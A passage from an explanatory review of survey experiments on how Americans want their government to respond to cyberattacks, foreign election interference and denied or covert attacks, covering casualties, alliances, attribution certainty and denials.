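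The target and the stated reason for the attack mattered less. People reacted similarly to the hacking of a hospital and of a business in scenarios that listed the deaths and damage separately. An attack on a hospital is alarming largely because patients may die, so once respondents know how many people died, they learn little more about the harm from being told that the target was a hospital.

The small effect of motive also casts some doubt on the idea that people are more lenient towards cyberattacks because they suspect the hackers did not mean to do so much damage. It does not rule the idea out, because an attacker's motive is different from how much harm they intend. Someone may hack a power grid for political reasons without expecting anyone to die.

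### Who attacked, and whether the parties agree

The type of attacker made more difference. Leal and Musgrave found that people wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers. One likely reason is that states and organised groups can attack again, so punishing them may prevent further harm. Another is that a country can impose sanctions on a foreign government or bomb its military bases, but the obvious response to a lone hacker is to arrest him.

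Respondents judged domestic and international attacks in broadly similar ways. The World quotes Leal and Musgrave as finding that the pressure for harsher responses to severe attacks was especially strong when the attacker was a US citizen. "Harsher" probably means something different in that case, since few people would expect the government to use military force against a hacker in the United States.

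The public's response also depends on which foreign country is suspected. In the discrete-choice experiment in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, the effect of doubt about the attacker varied with the suspect's identity and the respondent's party. Kreps and Das named only Russia, partly because they thought people would have suspected Russia anyway. They expected Russia's nuclear weapons to make Americans cautious, so they reasoned that support for airstrikes on Russia would suggest at least as much support for striking a weaker country. Respondents' written comments did express fear of escalation with a nuclear power. Writing for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in 2022, Leffel similarly suggested that Americans' answers about cyber operations in the war in Ukraine may have reflected reluctance to fight a powerful adversary directly.

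When Kreps and Das ran their study, Democrats were much more hostile to Russia than Republicans were. Russian hacking during the 2016 election had become a partisan issue, with Donald Trump questioning whether Russia was responsible. Yet 33% of Democrats, 36% of Republicans and 31% of independents supported airstrikes, and the differences were not statistically significant. Democrats appeared more supportive than the others only on sanctions. Fear of war with Russia may have mattered more to respondents than their opinion of the country.

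Respondents from different parties answered alike, but bipartisan support for the intelligence assessment raised support for sanctions, a cyberattack and airstrikes by about 6 points each. This effect was much smaller than that of deaths. Kreps and Das suggest that agreement between the parties is rare enough in a polarised country for people to take it as evidence that the assessment is sound. Whether the assessment used "probably" or "almost certainly" had no appreciable effect, and Kreps and Das wondered whether the information about the parties had distracted people from the wording.

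### Attacks on allies

In all of these experiments the victims were Americans. The United States has also promised to defend its allies, and NATO and the US-Japan alliance have both said their commitments can cover cyberattacks. Lindsey Guenther and Paul Musgrave (2022) asked Americans about hypothetical Russian cyberattacks on a NATO member. According to Gomez and Winger's *Public opinion and alliance commitments in cybersecurity* (2024), Guenther and Musgrave found that a treaty commitment significantly raised support for helping the ally, especially when the attack caused casualties. Fear of further retaliation reduced support, which also depended on whether the target was civilian.

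Gomez and Winger surveyed 1,424 Americans in December 2022 to see whether the pattern extended beyond NATO. Respondents read about a destructive cyberattack by Russia on the United Kingdom or by China on Japan. Half also read that the United States and the ally had committed to defend each other. Independently of that, half read that more than a hundred of the ally's citizens had died. This gave eight versions, with about 178 readers each. Respondents rated their support for cyber retaliation and for conventional military retaliation on a six-point scale.

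The retaliation questions asked whether the United States should retaliate "despite the possibility of an equivalent retaliatory strike" against American critical infrastructure (in the cyber question) or American military interests (in the conventional one). People asked about imaginary wars tend to overlook the future consequences, which they will never face. If a leader ordered a real strike, opponents and journalists would point out the danger, so answers given without such a warning probably overstate the support that would last.

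Average support was 3.37 for cyber retaliation and 3.26 for conventional retaliation, both slightly below the midpoint of 3.5. The warning may have lowered these averages, but everyone received it, so the experiment cannot show by how much. The two questions also warned of different dangers, which complicates the comparison. A strike on critical infrastructure could cut off a respondent's own electricity, while a strike on military interests might happen far away. Americans might have preferred cyber retaliation by more than 0.11 points if both questions had warned of the same danger.

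Reminding respondents of the treaty increased support for cyber retaliation but had no significant effect on support for conventional retaliation. This result probably understates the importance of the alliance, since many respondents must have already known that the United Kingdom and Japan are American allies. It measures the effect of being told about the commitment, which is useful to a government deciding whether to emphasise the commitment in a speech.

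Respondents also supported cyber retaliation more when Russia had attacked the United Kingdom than when China had attacked Japan. Gomez and Winger changed both the attacker and the victim, so the difference may have arisen because Americans felt closer to the British or because they were more willing to confront Russia. The survey took place ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a repeat in calmer times might find a smaller difference.

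The deaths of more than a hundred people in the allied country had no significant effect on support for either kind of retaliation. Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast with Kreps and Das. Adjusted for how much people's answers varied, a 32-point jump in support for airstrikes would equal almost a full point on this six-point scale, and with 1,424 respondents the experiment could reliably detect an effect a quarter of that size. Gomez and Winger conclude that Americans may react strongly to American deaths but have less concern for allies. The warning may also explain the result, because people who read about a deadly cyberattack may have imagined a deadlier counterstrike on the United States.

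This finding is less settled than the one about treaties. Guenther and Musgrave found that casualties did matter for a NATO ally. Gomez and Winger also described respondents as sensitive to allied casualties in the abstract of their December 2023 preprint, but the published abstract mentions only sensitivity to treaty obligations. In both versions, the results varied with how much respondents knew about cyber security.

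### What people know about cyber security

Most respondents knew little about cyber security. Their average score on the questions about it was 0.29, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. Gomez and Winger tested whether the treaty reminder and the deaths affected people with higher scores differently.

The treaty reminder's effect on support for cyber retaliation was 0.79 points larger for someone who answered every knowledge question correctly than for someone who got them all wrong (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.40). For conventional retaliation, it was 0.61 points larger (0.02 to 1.20). By the same comparison, the effect of deaths on support for cyber retaliation was 0.74 points smaller. Differences between typical people are smaller than these figures. For a respondent one standard deviation above the average, with a knowledge score of about 0.53, the treaty reminder's effect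 would be 0.19 points larger and the effect of deaths 0.18 points smaller than for an average respondent. Better-informed respondents did not distinguish between the European and Asian scenarios.

It is unclear why knowledge would weaken the effect of deaths. People who follow the subject know that cyberattacks have almost never killed anyone, so they may not have believed the scenario. Or they may have believed it and become more worried about what the attacker could do next. The difference matters to a government because, if informed people only doubted the scenario, a real attack that killed a hundred people would remove the doubt, and they might then react like everyone else.

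Gomez and Winger expect public reactions to change as cyberattacks become familiar, with more people accepting that alliances cover them. Their evidence is indirect because they did not teach anyone about cyber security. People who already know about it differ from others in many ways, and controlling for ideology, political knowledge and demographics removes only some of those differences. A stronger test would give a randomly chosen group a short lesson on cyberattacks before they read the vignette.

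### Serious harm without deaths

Election interference can do a country great harm without killing anyone or damaging property. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans to imagine that China, Pakistan or Turkey had taken sides in the 2024 presidential election and that its favoured candidate had won. In some versions, the foreign government endorsed a candidate, sometimes also threatening to rethink its economic and military ties with the United States if the other candidate won. In others, it gave $50 million to a campaign, spread true or false stories on social media, or hacked voting machines and changed the official count. In a control version, rumours of a plot turned out to be false.

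*What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (Tomz and Weeks, 2019) reported results from 2,948 adults. Only 5% disapproved of the foreign country's behaviour when it stayed out of the election. The table shows how much each kind of interference added to that figure.

| Foreign country's action | Increase in disapproval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 |
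| Endorsed a candidate and made a threat | 52 |
| Spread damaging but true information | 75 |
| Spread lies | 81 |
| Hacked into voting machines | 85 |
| Gave money | 86 |

About 90% of people disapproved of hacking the vote count, almost the same share as disapproved of giving money to a campaign. When nearly everyone disapproves, this measure cannot distinguish mild disapproval from outrage, so it may hide a difference in how strongly people objected. Tomz and Weeks estimate that disapproval was 26 points higher among people who believed the interference had given the favoured candidate an advantage. This suggests that people judge even non-physical attacks by their effects, although those who already disapproved may have been more willing to believe that the interference had worked.

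Respondents could support or oppose cutting off diplomatic relations, imposing economic sanctions, threatening force and launching a military strike. Despite their disapproval, they rejected the military responses, even when the foreign power had acted against their own party. Tomz and Weeks conclude that a state can weaken and divide an adversary this way without provoking the demand for retaliation that a conventional attack usually would. Their scenarios did not include a conventional attack, so that comparison relies on other research.

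Democrats and Republicans also reacted differently, which they had not done in the experiment by Kreps and Das. Disapproval among Democrats rose by 53 points when a foreign country endorsed the Republican but by 26 points when it endorsed the Democrat, and Republicans showed a similar bias. Americans were also more inclined to seek retaliation when the interference helped the other side. The results of the two experiments probably differ because a meltdown or a bank theft hurts members of both parties, whereas rigging an election helps one of them. An attacker who harms only part of the country may therefore face less demand for retaliation than one who does the same amount of harm to everyone.

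Public opinion after a real attack was similar. In December 2020, Americans learned that Russian intelligence had used software from the company SolarWinds to steal information from large companies and federal agencies, including the Pentagon and the Treasury. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken soon afterwards. Sanctions were the preferred response of 42%, a cyber or physical operation of another 42%, and a public denunciation of 9%, while 6% opposed any response. When asked about a hypothetical physical intrusion in which Russian-sponsored attackers stole personal data, more than two-thirds preferred an offensive response.

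The article's figures by sex do not match its total. It reports that 59% of men and 40% of women supported an offensive response, which would average about 50% in an evenly divided sample. In the same breakdown, 25% of men and 13% of women, or about a fifth overall, wanted a physical attack on Russia. That is close to the roughly 17% who supported airstrikes after the bank thefts in Kreps and Das's experiment, though the two surveys asked different questions.

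There is some evidence that attacks without deaths can still create pressure for a strong response. In *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation*, Shandler, Gross and Canetti argue that researchers have paid too much attention to physical destruction, and that even an apparently minor cyberattack can traumatise civilians. They propose measuring an attack's gravity by the distress it causes. But distress does not necessarily lead to support for force. In the train experiment, people who watched the video about the theft of passengers' money were angrier than people who watched no video, but their anger had only a small effect on support for retaliation.

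The best estimate is that after a costly cyberattack with no deaths, most Americans would support sanctions, many would support hacking back, and perhaps one in five would support bombing the country responsible. The last figure is the least certain because it comes from responses to attacks attributed to Russia, whose nuclear weapons make bombing unusually dangerous. Economic damage could raise it, since Leal and Musgrave found that people treated billions in losses like several deaths.

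Theft, espionage and election interference also leave buildings and machines intact. If a cyberattack burned out a power station's turbines or a data centre without hurting anyone, people could see the wreckage on the news and might regard the attack as closer to a bombing. Kreps and Das ended their article by asking how the public would respond to less severe physical attacks on infrastructure, with few deaths or none. Leal and Musgrave's scenarios come closest to answering this, but they describe the destruction as a sum of money, which may provoke less anger than pictures of a burning building.

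## Uncertainty about who attacked

In most of the experiments described so far, respondents knew which country or group was under suspicion. After a real attack, the government may need months to find a suspect. According to The National Interest, the SolarWinds intrusion began in March 2020 but went undiscovered until December. Most American experts then thought Russia was very likely responsible, and Russia denied it.

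Hedgecock and Sukin studied this uncertainty in a 2023 experiment that varied the certainty and timing of attribution independently of the weapon and the damage.

### Separating the weapon from the doubt

Covertness affected support for retaliation more than anything else Hedgecock and Sukin varied. Slow discovery and uncertain attribution both reduced support, for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. The scale of the attack made no clear difference, so Hedgecock and Sukin found no evidence for the effects-based view.

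An invented example shows why it matters that they varied the weapon and the doubt separately. Suppose these are the percentages of people who would support an airstrike:

| Attack | Government is certain who did it | Government is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | 65 | 40 |
| Malware | 60 | 35 |

In this example, the weapon changes support by 5 points and certainty about the attacker changes it by 25. If the vignettes mentioned only the weapon, and readers assumed that missiles, unlike malware, can be traced, the researcher would compare 65% with 35% and report a cyber discount of 30 points. Of those, 25 would come from readers treating the cyberattack as covert and the missile attack as overt.

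The same problem affects the SolarWinds poll, which Hedgecock and Sukin ran with Leah Matchett. Americans were much more willing to support an offensive response after a hypothetical break-in than after the hack. The gap looks like a large cyber discount, but respondents were told that Russia had sponsored the break-in, whereas the real hack had gone unnoticed for months and President Trump was saying that the media had exaggerated it. Many respondents also knew little about the hack. Only 48% had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it. Of that group, 39% wanted a cyber response, compared with 27% of those who had seen less.

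The result for covert physical attacks matters most to the firebreak debate because it means people are also less supportive of retaliation after a bombing that is hard to trace.

The weapon may still matter. In the invented table, certainty matters five times as much as the weapon, but support for retaliation is 5 points lower after a cyberattack even when the government is certain. Such a ranking also depends on how far the researcher varies each feature. Certainty will look very important if the vignettes range from a guess to a confession, and much less important if they range from 80% to 90% certainty.

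Sukin and Hedgecock give two reasons why people may hesitate to support retaliation when they are unsure who attacked. Punishment may seem just only if it falls on the right culprit, and a country that retaliates without convincing others of the culprit's guilt may damage its reputation. The effect of delay is harder to explain. Anger may fade over the months, or retaliation may start to look like a new attack. Respondents may also take a long investigation as a sign that the evidence is weak, in which case delay reduces support partly by making them doubt who attacked.

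### How certain people want to be

Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler designed the discrete-choice experiment in *Cyberattacks and public opinion* to find out how much certainty about the attacker people need before they support retaliation. According to Georgia Tech, the scenarios varied the suspect, the percentage of certainty, the proposed retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate.

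Support for retaliation was lower when the government was less certain who had attacked. The researchers put the threshold for public support at about 60% certainty, but it varied with the suspect. When the government was 50% sure who was responsible, respondents leaned more towards retaliation if the suspect was China than if it was England. Whether the suspect was a rival or an ally mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

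Support can rise gradually with certainty and still have a threshold like this, at 60%. Researchers often fit a smooth curve to people's choices, and one natural definition of the threshold is the point on the curve where half of people prefer to retaliate. The table gives an invented example, with the percentage who would support retaliation at each level of certainty.

| Certainty about the suspect | Suspect is a rival | Suspect is an ally |
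|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 18 |
| 60% | 60 | 31 |
| 70% | 69 | 48 |
| 80% | 77 | 65 |
| 90% | 83 | 79 |
| 100% | 88 | 88 |

These numbers come from a logistic curve, in which the share supporting retaliation is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For the rival, x = −2 + 4c, where c is the certainty written as a fraction. For the ally, x = −5 + 7c. Support reaches half when x is zero, at 50% certainty for the rival and about 71% for the ally. Averaged over the two suspects, support would reach half at about 64% certainty, which is too high for the rival and too low for the ally.

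The curve is also steeper for an ally, so the same loss of certainty reduces support for retaliation more. Jardine, Porter and Shandler found this kind of pattern and describe allies as having a reservoir of goodwill that amplifies the effect of uncertainty. People give a friendly country the benefit of the doubt while its responsibility is uncertain.

By most measures, 60% certainty is a low standard of proof, a little above the "more likely than not" test that civil courts use and far below what criminal courts require. If intelligence agencies' percentages are accurate, a government that retaliated every time it was 60% sure would punish the wrong country four times in ten.

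The single figure also covers economic, diplomatic and military responses, and people probably do not want the same certainty for all three. *Pick Your Poison* (Jardine and Porter 2020), an earlier discrete-choice experiment, found that doubt about the attacker reduced support for the more severe forms of retaliation. A country that is 60% sure might therefore find enough support for sanctions but not for an airstrike. Doubt weakens deterrence, because an attacker who expects to stay hidden has less to fear, but it also makes the victim less likely to escalate, which Jardine and Porter call a paradox.

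Kreps and Das, by contrast, found no appreciable difference in support between "probably" and "almost certainly". American intelligence guidelines put "probably" at 55 to 80% and "almost certainly" at 95 to 99%, so both terms are mostly above the 60% threshold. That doesn't fully explain the result, because support should keep rising as certainty increases beyond the threshold. In the invented table, support rises by almost 20 points as certainty that a rival was responsible goes from 70% to nearly 100%, and an experiment with 2,000 people would easily detect a difference that large.

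The format of the question may explain more. People can hardly miss the difference between "70%" and "40%" when they see the two side by side, but may pay no attention to the word "probably" in a paragraph about a nuclear meltdown. Russia was also a rival, and people are less inclined to give rivals the benefit of the doubt. Governments usually accuse each other in words instead of percentages, so a small change in stated confidence may matter less after a real attack than it did in the experiment with percentages.

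### Who makes the accusation

Ordinary people cannot examine the evidence from a hacked network, so their certainty depends on whom they trust. Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, ran a survey and two experiments on how Americans judge claims about who was behind a cyberattack. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the threat from Russia in cyberspace, but they reacted similarly when independent experts or intelligence agencies assessed a particular accusation. Both responded much more favourably to the experts than to the agencies.

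Believing an accusation did not always lead people to support the response. In one of the experiments, Democrats appeared to answer strategically to avoid endorsing a proposal by then-President Donald Trump. Leal and Musgrave interpret much of the apparent partisan disagreement as cheerleading, with people expressing loyalty to their side more than sincere beliefs about the facts. This fits the modest effect of bipartisan agreement in Kreps and Das's experiment.

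A government that wants public support for retaliation therefore has reason to let outsiders check its evidence, but this carries risks. Sukin and Hedgecock note that publishing the evidence may draw attention to unrepaired flaws or reveal how the government detects intruders. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, cite Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who call this the "disclosure dilemma". If the government keeps its evidence secret, other countries cannot verify the accusation.

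A government that has been attacked sometimes hides the attacker's identity from its public. During the Korean War, the United States concealed intelligence that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting its forces. Pischedda and colleagues cite this as an example of two adversaries limiting a conflict by keeping it secret. In such cases, a lack of public demand for retaliation does not explain the government's restraint, because the government had already chosen restraint and withheld the information that might have created that demand.

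The public may even mistake an accident for an attack. According to Georgia Tech, employee error caused the 2021 incident at a Florida water plant. Shandler told the university that people react strongly to such events even when they do not know who is responsible, and that they imagine something much worse than the reality. He recommends that authorities share more information. The experiments on certainty do not test false beliefs that an attack occurred, because their vignettes tell respondents that one did.

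### Anger and the obvious suspect

Uncertainty about who attacked protects the attacker only if people feel uncertain. Pischedda and colleagues argue that people whose country has been attacked are quicker to decide who did it. Earlier psychological research had found that anger makes people feel certain, want someone to blame and dismiss evidence that does not fit their view. Citizens of the victim country are angrier than outsiders, so they should be more confident about the culprit even if everyone has the same information.

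To test this, the researchers recruited 402 American adults through the survey company Qualtrics. They all read about a fictional terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties and saw a photograph of a building torn apart by an explosion. In the story, intelligence agencies and the media pointed to the Sons of Freedom, an invented group that wanted foreign troops to leave its homeland, "Ruritania". There were four versions, each read by about 100 people, which differed in whether the attack struck "your country" or "a foreign country" and whether the group had claimed responsibility.

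Respondents then chose the most likely attacker from a list and rated their confidence. When nobody had claimed the attack, 34% of those who read about a foreign country were at least somewhat confident that the Sons of Freedom had done it, compared with 51% of those who read about their own country. When the group had claimed responsibility, the difference was not significant. The researchers had expected this because a claim leaves much less room for interpretation.

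With about 100 people in each group, the 17-point gap has a standard error of about 6.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 31 points. This is reasonably good evidence that people judge an attack on their own country differently, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. People counted as confident even if they were only "somewhat confident", yet about half of those whose own country had been attacked did not confidently blame the group that their intelligence agencies suspected.

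People in different countries, such as Estonians and Germans, might disagree about a Russian cyberattack because they saw different intelligence or already held different opinions of Russia. The experiment avoids these differences because all its respondents lived in the United States, read the same evidence and had never heard of the suspect.

The evidence that anger caused the difference is weaker. When asked to pick the word that best described how they felt, 33% of those whose country had been attacked chose anger, compared with 20% of the others. Pischedda and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate that anger accounted for about a quarter of the total effect on confident attribution, or about 4 of the 17 points. People whose country had been attacked were also more likely to feel afraid and less likely to feel confused. Fear did not explain the difference in attribution. The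 lower rate of confusion seemed to explain some of it until the researchers included anger in the same analysis.

As in the train experiment, the researchers did not assign anger at random. They also asked respondents to name the attacker first and report their feelings at the end, because earlier research had found that labelling an emotion weakens its influence on judgement. This order was sensible, but it means some respondents may have become angry because they had just decided who was to blame.

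Another possible explanation is that people care more about an attack on their own country and think harder about it. Pischedda and colleagues reply that careful readers should have noticed that nobody had claimed the attack and become less sure. They also found no significant difference in how long the two groups spent on the survey, so this rough measure of effort doesn't support the explanation. The remaining three-quarters of the effect has no clear explanation.

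### What anonymity still protects

Pischedda and colleagues did not ask whether respondents wanted to retaliate. Adding their 17 points to the results of the other experiments would also be a mistake, because the Americans who answered Jardine, Porter and Shandler's questions were already thinking about attacks on the United States. The 60% threshold therefore already reflects whatever anger a written scenario can produce. A real attack would probably make people much angrier, so the public might support retaliation on weaker evidence than the experiment suggests.

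The difference between victims and outsiders matters most for how other countries react. An attacker that stays silent may not convince the victim's public that it is innocent, but it may still leave enough doubt to keep the victim's allies out of the dispute. After the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, Estonian leaders accused Russia, while officials in other NATO countries declined to name a culprit. In 2019 the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, but Germany and Japan thought the evidence was insufficient.

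Pischedda and colleagues doubt that secret intelligence explains these disagreements, because NATO members share much of it and Washington worked hard to persuade both Germany and Japan. But governments also have diplomatic reasons to speak or stay silent. After the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine, only Syria and Belarus, both allies of Russia, blamed Kyiv. The experiment is useful because cases like these cannot show how much of the disagreement came from anger.

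This split between victims and outsiders suits an attacker who wants to make a threat. A state that hits its rival's oil tankers to force a concession needs the rival to guess who did it, or the rival will not know what to concede. It also wants everyone else to remain unsure. But a saboteur who only wants to destroy something and escape punishment gains nothing if the victim is confident about who did it.

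Much also depends on whether there is an obvious suspect. In Pischedda and colleagues' experiment, the intelligence agencies had named one, the Sons of Freedom. Of the 245 cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's study who read about an attack by insurgents with no named sponsor, 104 thought that no state was behind it, and the rest disagreed about which state was. Iran was the most common choice with 44 cadets, followed by China with 29, Russia with 20 and Somalia with 9.

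An attacker is therefore safer when several other states are plausible suspects than when its own motive is plain. If the public readily suspects China, for example, another state could attack the United States and leave false clues pointing to Beijing. Pischedda and colleagues warn that retaliation against the wrong suspect could set off a conflict that neither side intended.

A government can also be unsure who attacked even when the public is confident. After the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in 2000, American officials suspected al-Qaeda, which had threatened American forces before. Presidents Clinton and Bush both chose not to retaliate because the evidence did not establish with certainty who was responsible.

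### Why damage mattered more in other experiments

Hedgecock and Sukin found that scale made no clear difference, which seems to conflict with several experiments in which harm mattered, sometimes a great deal. Those experiments compared different kinds of harm and asked different questions.

| Experiment | Harm compared | Question | Effect of greater harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Das | Theft of billions of dollars, or meltdowns that killed hundreds or thousands | Support for airstrikes | About 32 points more support |
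| Kreps and Das | The same | Support for sanctions or a cyberattack | None |
| Shandler and colleagues | Theft of tens of millions of dollars, or seven deaths | Average support for cyber and missile strikes, from 1 to 6 | 0.21 points more support |
| Leal and Musgrave | A range of deaths and economic losses | How harsh the retaliation should be | Harsher, but not in proportion |
| Hedgecock and Sukin | Attacks of different scales | Support for retaliation | No clear effect |

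Harm affected support most when respondents were asked about severe force. If Kreps and Das had asked only whether the United States should retaliate in some way, nearly everyone might have agreed after either attack, and the effect of deaths would have disappeared. Hedgecock and Sukin left the form of retaliation open, so it is unsurprising that they found high support at every scale.

The kind of harm also mattered far more than the amount in Kreps and Das's experiment. An experiment that varies only the size of an attack should therefore find a smaller effect than one that compares stolen money with civilian deaths.

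Doubt about the attacker could also hide the effect of damage. Suppose a deadlier attack raises support for retaliation by 20 points when the government knows who did it, but has no effect when the government has little idea, because people still don't know whom to punish. If half of the vignettes describe a known attacker and half an unknown one, the average effect of damage is 10 points. Hedgecock and Sukin's vignettes varied certainty about the attacker, but the railway videos did not, and Kreps and Das always named Russia as the suspect.

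Alternatively, more deaths may make people angrier, and anger may make them surer of a suspect's guilt even when the evidence is weak. A very deadly attack would then increase support for retaliation without better evidence about who did it. Pischedda and colleagues described an attack with hundreds of casualties in every version, so their results cannot show whether people would be as quick to blame someone for an attack that only destroyed equipment. An experiment could test this by varying both the number of deaths and the certainty about the attacker, asking respondents whom they blame, and then asking separately whether they support sanctions, cyber operations and airstrikes.

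## Attacks that are denied or carried out through proxies

A state can deny an attack even when the evidence against it is public. Russia denied for more than a year that its soldiers were fighting in eastern Ukraine, although outside observers had quickly identified them. Sukin and Hedgecock point out that Iran likewise denied involvement in the 2019 strikes on Saudi oil facilities, although video footage contradicted the denial. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) call such attacks "nominally covert" because the state's role is known but the state does not admit it.

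The effect of these denials is unclear. If nobody believes a denial, it creates no doubt about the culprit, and a blatant lie might make people angrier. Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment can't be used to test this, because respondents learned who attacked only from their own government and heard nothing from the accused. Bloch and McManus gave people public evidence and varied what the accused country said about it.

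### Three experiments on sunken tankers

In September 2022, 954 Americans recruited through the survey company Lucid read a fictional news report about an attack on US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf that sank two of them. In the report, independent observers said the attacking ships looked like Iranian naval vessels. Half of the respondents then read that Iran's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the other half read that he had denied involvement. The report did not mention deaths.

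Respondents rated four American responses from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly favour): publicly condemning Iran, imposing sanctions, bombing an Iranian military base, and declaring war and invading. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into an escalation score from 0 to 100. The score was 13.7 points lower after a denial than after a confession (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 16). The difference is more than half a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary), a large effect for one changed sentence.

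Support for an airstrike was 22% lower after a denial than after a confession, and support for war was 19% lower. These figures are falls in the average rating, not the share of people who changed their minds. They also depend partly on how the researchers numbered the answers. A fall from 3 to 2.34, for example, is 22%, but if the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the fall would be from 2 to 1.34, or 33%.

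A second experiment, with 477 people, used the same report but replaced Iran with Qatar, which has much friendlier relations with the United States. Denial lowered the escalation score by 20.4 points, which is 6.7 points (about 50%) more than in the Iran experiment. The 95% interval for that difference is about 2 to 11 points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In July 2023, Bloch and McManus ran a third experiment, in which 492 people read much stronger evidence against Iran. In the scenario, sailors on several ships identified the attackers as Iranian, and the US government released satellite images showing that the attackers' ships came from Iran. Foreign intelligence and independent journalists also provided evidence that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. Bloch and McManus acknowledge that the public rarely gets this much evidence after a real attack.

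Denial now lowered the score by only 3.0 points, less than a quarter of the original effect. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 0.4, so the result missed the preregistered standard of significance. It met that standard in an alternative analysis that adjusted for age, income, party and other demographics. Support for condemnation and sanctions fell significantly, but support for airstrikes and war did not. The gap between the two Iran experiments is too large to be due to chance, but they took place ten months apart with different samples.

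### A denial compared with a confession

All three experiments compared a denial with a confession, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from the denial. In the first two, observers had said only that the ships "looked like" Iranian or Qatari vessels, so a confession removed the remaining doubt. It may also have looked like a boast. In an invented example, the escalation score is 62 after a confession, 52 if Iran says nothing and 48 after a denial. Confessing would then account for 10 of the 14 points between confession and denial, and denying for only 4.

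Governments sometimes stay silent instead of denying an attack. Israel usually neither confirms nor denies involvement in assassinations, and the United States refused for years to acknowledge its drone campaign in Pakistan. Bloch and McManus considered adding versions with silence, ambiguous statements and partial denials, but began with the simplest comparison. They expect all three responses to calm the public less than a flat denial, since people may take silence as an admission of guilt. If they are right, a denial calms the public more than silence would, but nobody has measured that difference in this scenario.

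The experiments may also have made the denial more prominent than it would be after a real attack. According to the questionnaire in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*, respondents saw a three-line summary before they rated the American responses, and one line stated whether Iran had denied or claimed the attack. In the story, the American government did not reply to the denial. After a real attack, the president would probably call the denial a lie within hours, and news reports might soon mention it only in passing.

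### Doubt, reputation and insult

Bloch and McManus tested three explanations for why a denial might reduce demand for retaliation. One is that some people believe the denial. They may distrust the media and the government after the government's faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. They may also want to believe the accused country is innocent because they like it or dislike military action. People who doubt that Iran was responsible will fear bombing the wrong country.

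Another explanation is that ignoring a denied attack does less harm to the victim's reputation. An attacker who openly takes responsibility issues a challenge, and a country that ignores a public challenge looks weak. Bloch and McManus compare this to a professor who bans outside reading in class. The professor can plausibly fail to notice a student reading on a phone, but has to respond to one who holds up a newspaper. A denial gives the victim's government a similar excuse to do nothing. Even if the government openly blames the attacker, the denial may suggest that the attack was not meant as a challenge.

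The last explanation is that people feel less insulted when an attacker hides its role. Humiliation usually depends on believing that someone meant to humiliate you, and hiding seems to show less deliberate contempt. One objection is that a ridiculous denial insults people's intelligence. Bloch and McManus reply that anyone shrewd enough to recognise the lie will probably also understand that it is meant to avoid a confrontation.

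After rating the American responses, respondents answered questions about each explanation. They said whether Iran was definitely responsible, probably responsible, probably not responsible or definitely not responsible. They also estimated the chance that inaction would damage American credibility and encourage further attacks, and rated how insulted they felt. In the first experiment, people who read the denial were less certain of Iran's guilt, less worried about America's reputation and less insulted.

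Denial had its strongest effect on how certain people were that Iran was responsible, but few seem to have concluded that it was innocent. The average answer across both groups was 3.29 on a scale where 3 meant "probably responsible" and 4 meant "definitely responsible". Denial probably moved many people from "definitely" to "probably". A government that denies an attack may therefore benefit from doubt even if most people still think it is guilty.

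### How much each explanation accounts for

Bloch and McManus used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fall in the escalation score came from changes in each belief. Denial lowered concern about reputation by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale. The published estimates imply that each additional point of concern was associated with about 0.27 points more support for escalation among people who had read the same version of the story. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 3.0 points from reduced concern about reputation, which is 22% of the total fall of 13.8 points.

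The table gives the same calculation for all three explanations in the first experiment. The totals differ slightly because the researchers estimated each row separately.

| Explanation | Fall through this belief (points) | Total fall (points) | Share | Share after allowing for links between the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about who attacked | 4.42 | 14.01 | 32% | 21% |
| Less concern for reputation | 2.99 | 13.76 | 22% | 18% |
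| Less insult | 1.36 | 13.64 | 10% | 6% |

The first three shares can overlap, so their sum of 64% does not show how much of the effect they explain together. Someone who doubts that Iran attacked has less reason to feel insulted by Iran or to worry that inaction will look weak, so that doubt can count in all three rows. The last column uses a method that allows the beliefs to influence one another, and its shares add up to 45%.

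The ranking is less certain than the percentages suggest. Doubt had the largest share in every version of the analysis, but it was barely ahead of reputation with the method that allows for links between the beliefs. The size of doubt's share is also uncertain. *Denying the Obvious* gives a 95% interval of 2.3 to 6.8 points for the part of the fall explained by doubt, or about 17% to 49% of the total. Adjusting for demographic characteristics instead of political attitudes raises doubt's share to 46%.

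Doubt mattered more in the Qatar experiment, apparently because people found a denial more believable from Qatar than from Iran. It accounted for 12.1 of the 20.3 points (60%) by which denial lowered the escalation score, while the shares for reputation and insult stayed at 23% and 10%. Doubt lowered the score by 7.7 points more than in the Iran experiment, which is enough to explain the whole difference in denial's effect between the two countries.

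In the third experiment, where the evidence included satellite images and eyewitnesses, denial had a smaller effect on certainty than in the first, as expected. But the estimated fall in support through doubt was 5.3 points, slightly more than the original 4.4. Most of the rest of denial's effect disappeared. Apart from doubt, denial lowered support by 9.6 points in the first experiment but appeared to raise it by 2.9 points in the third, though that rise was not statistically significant.

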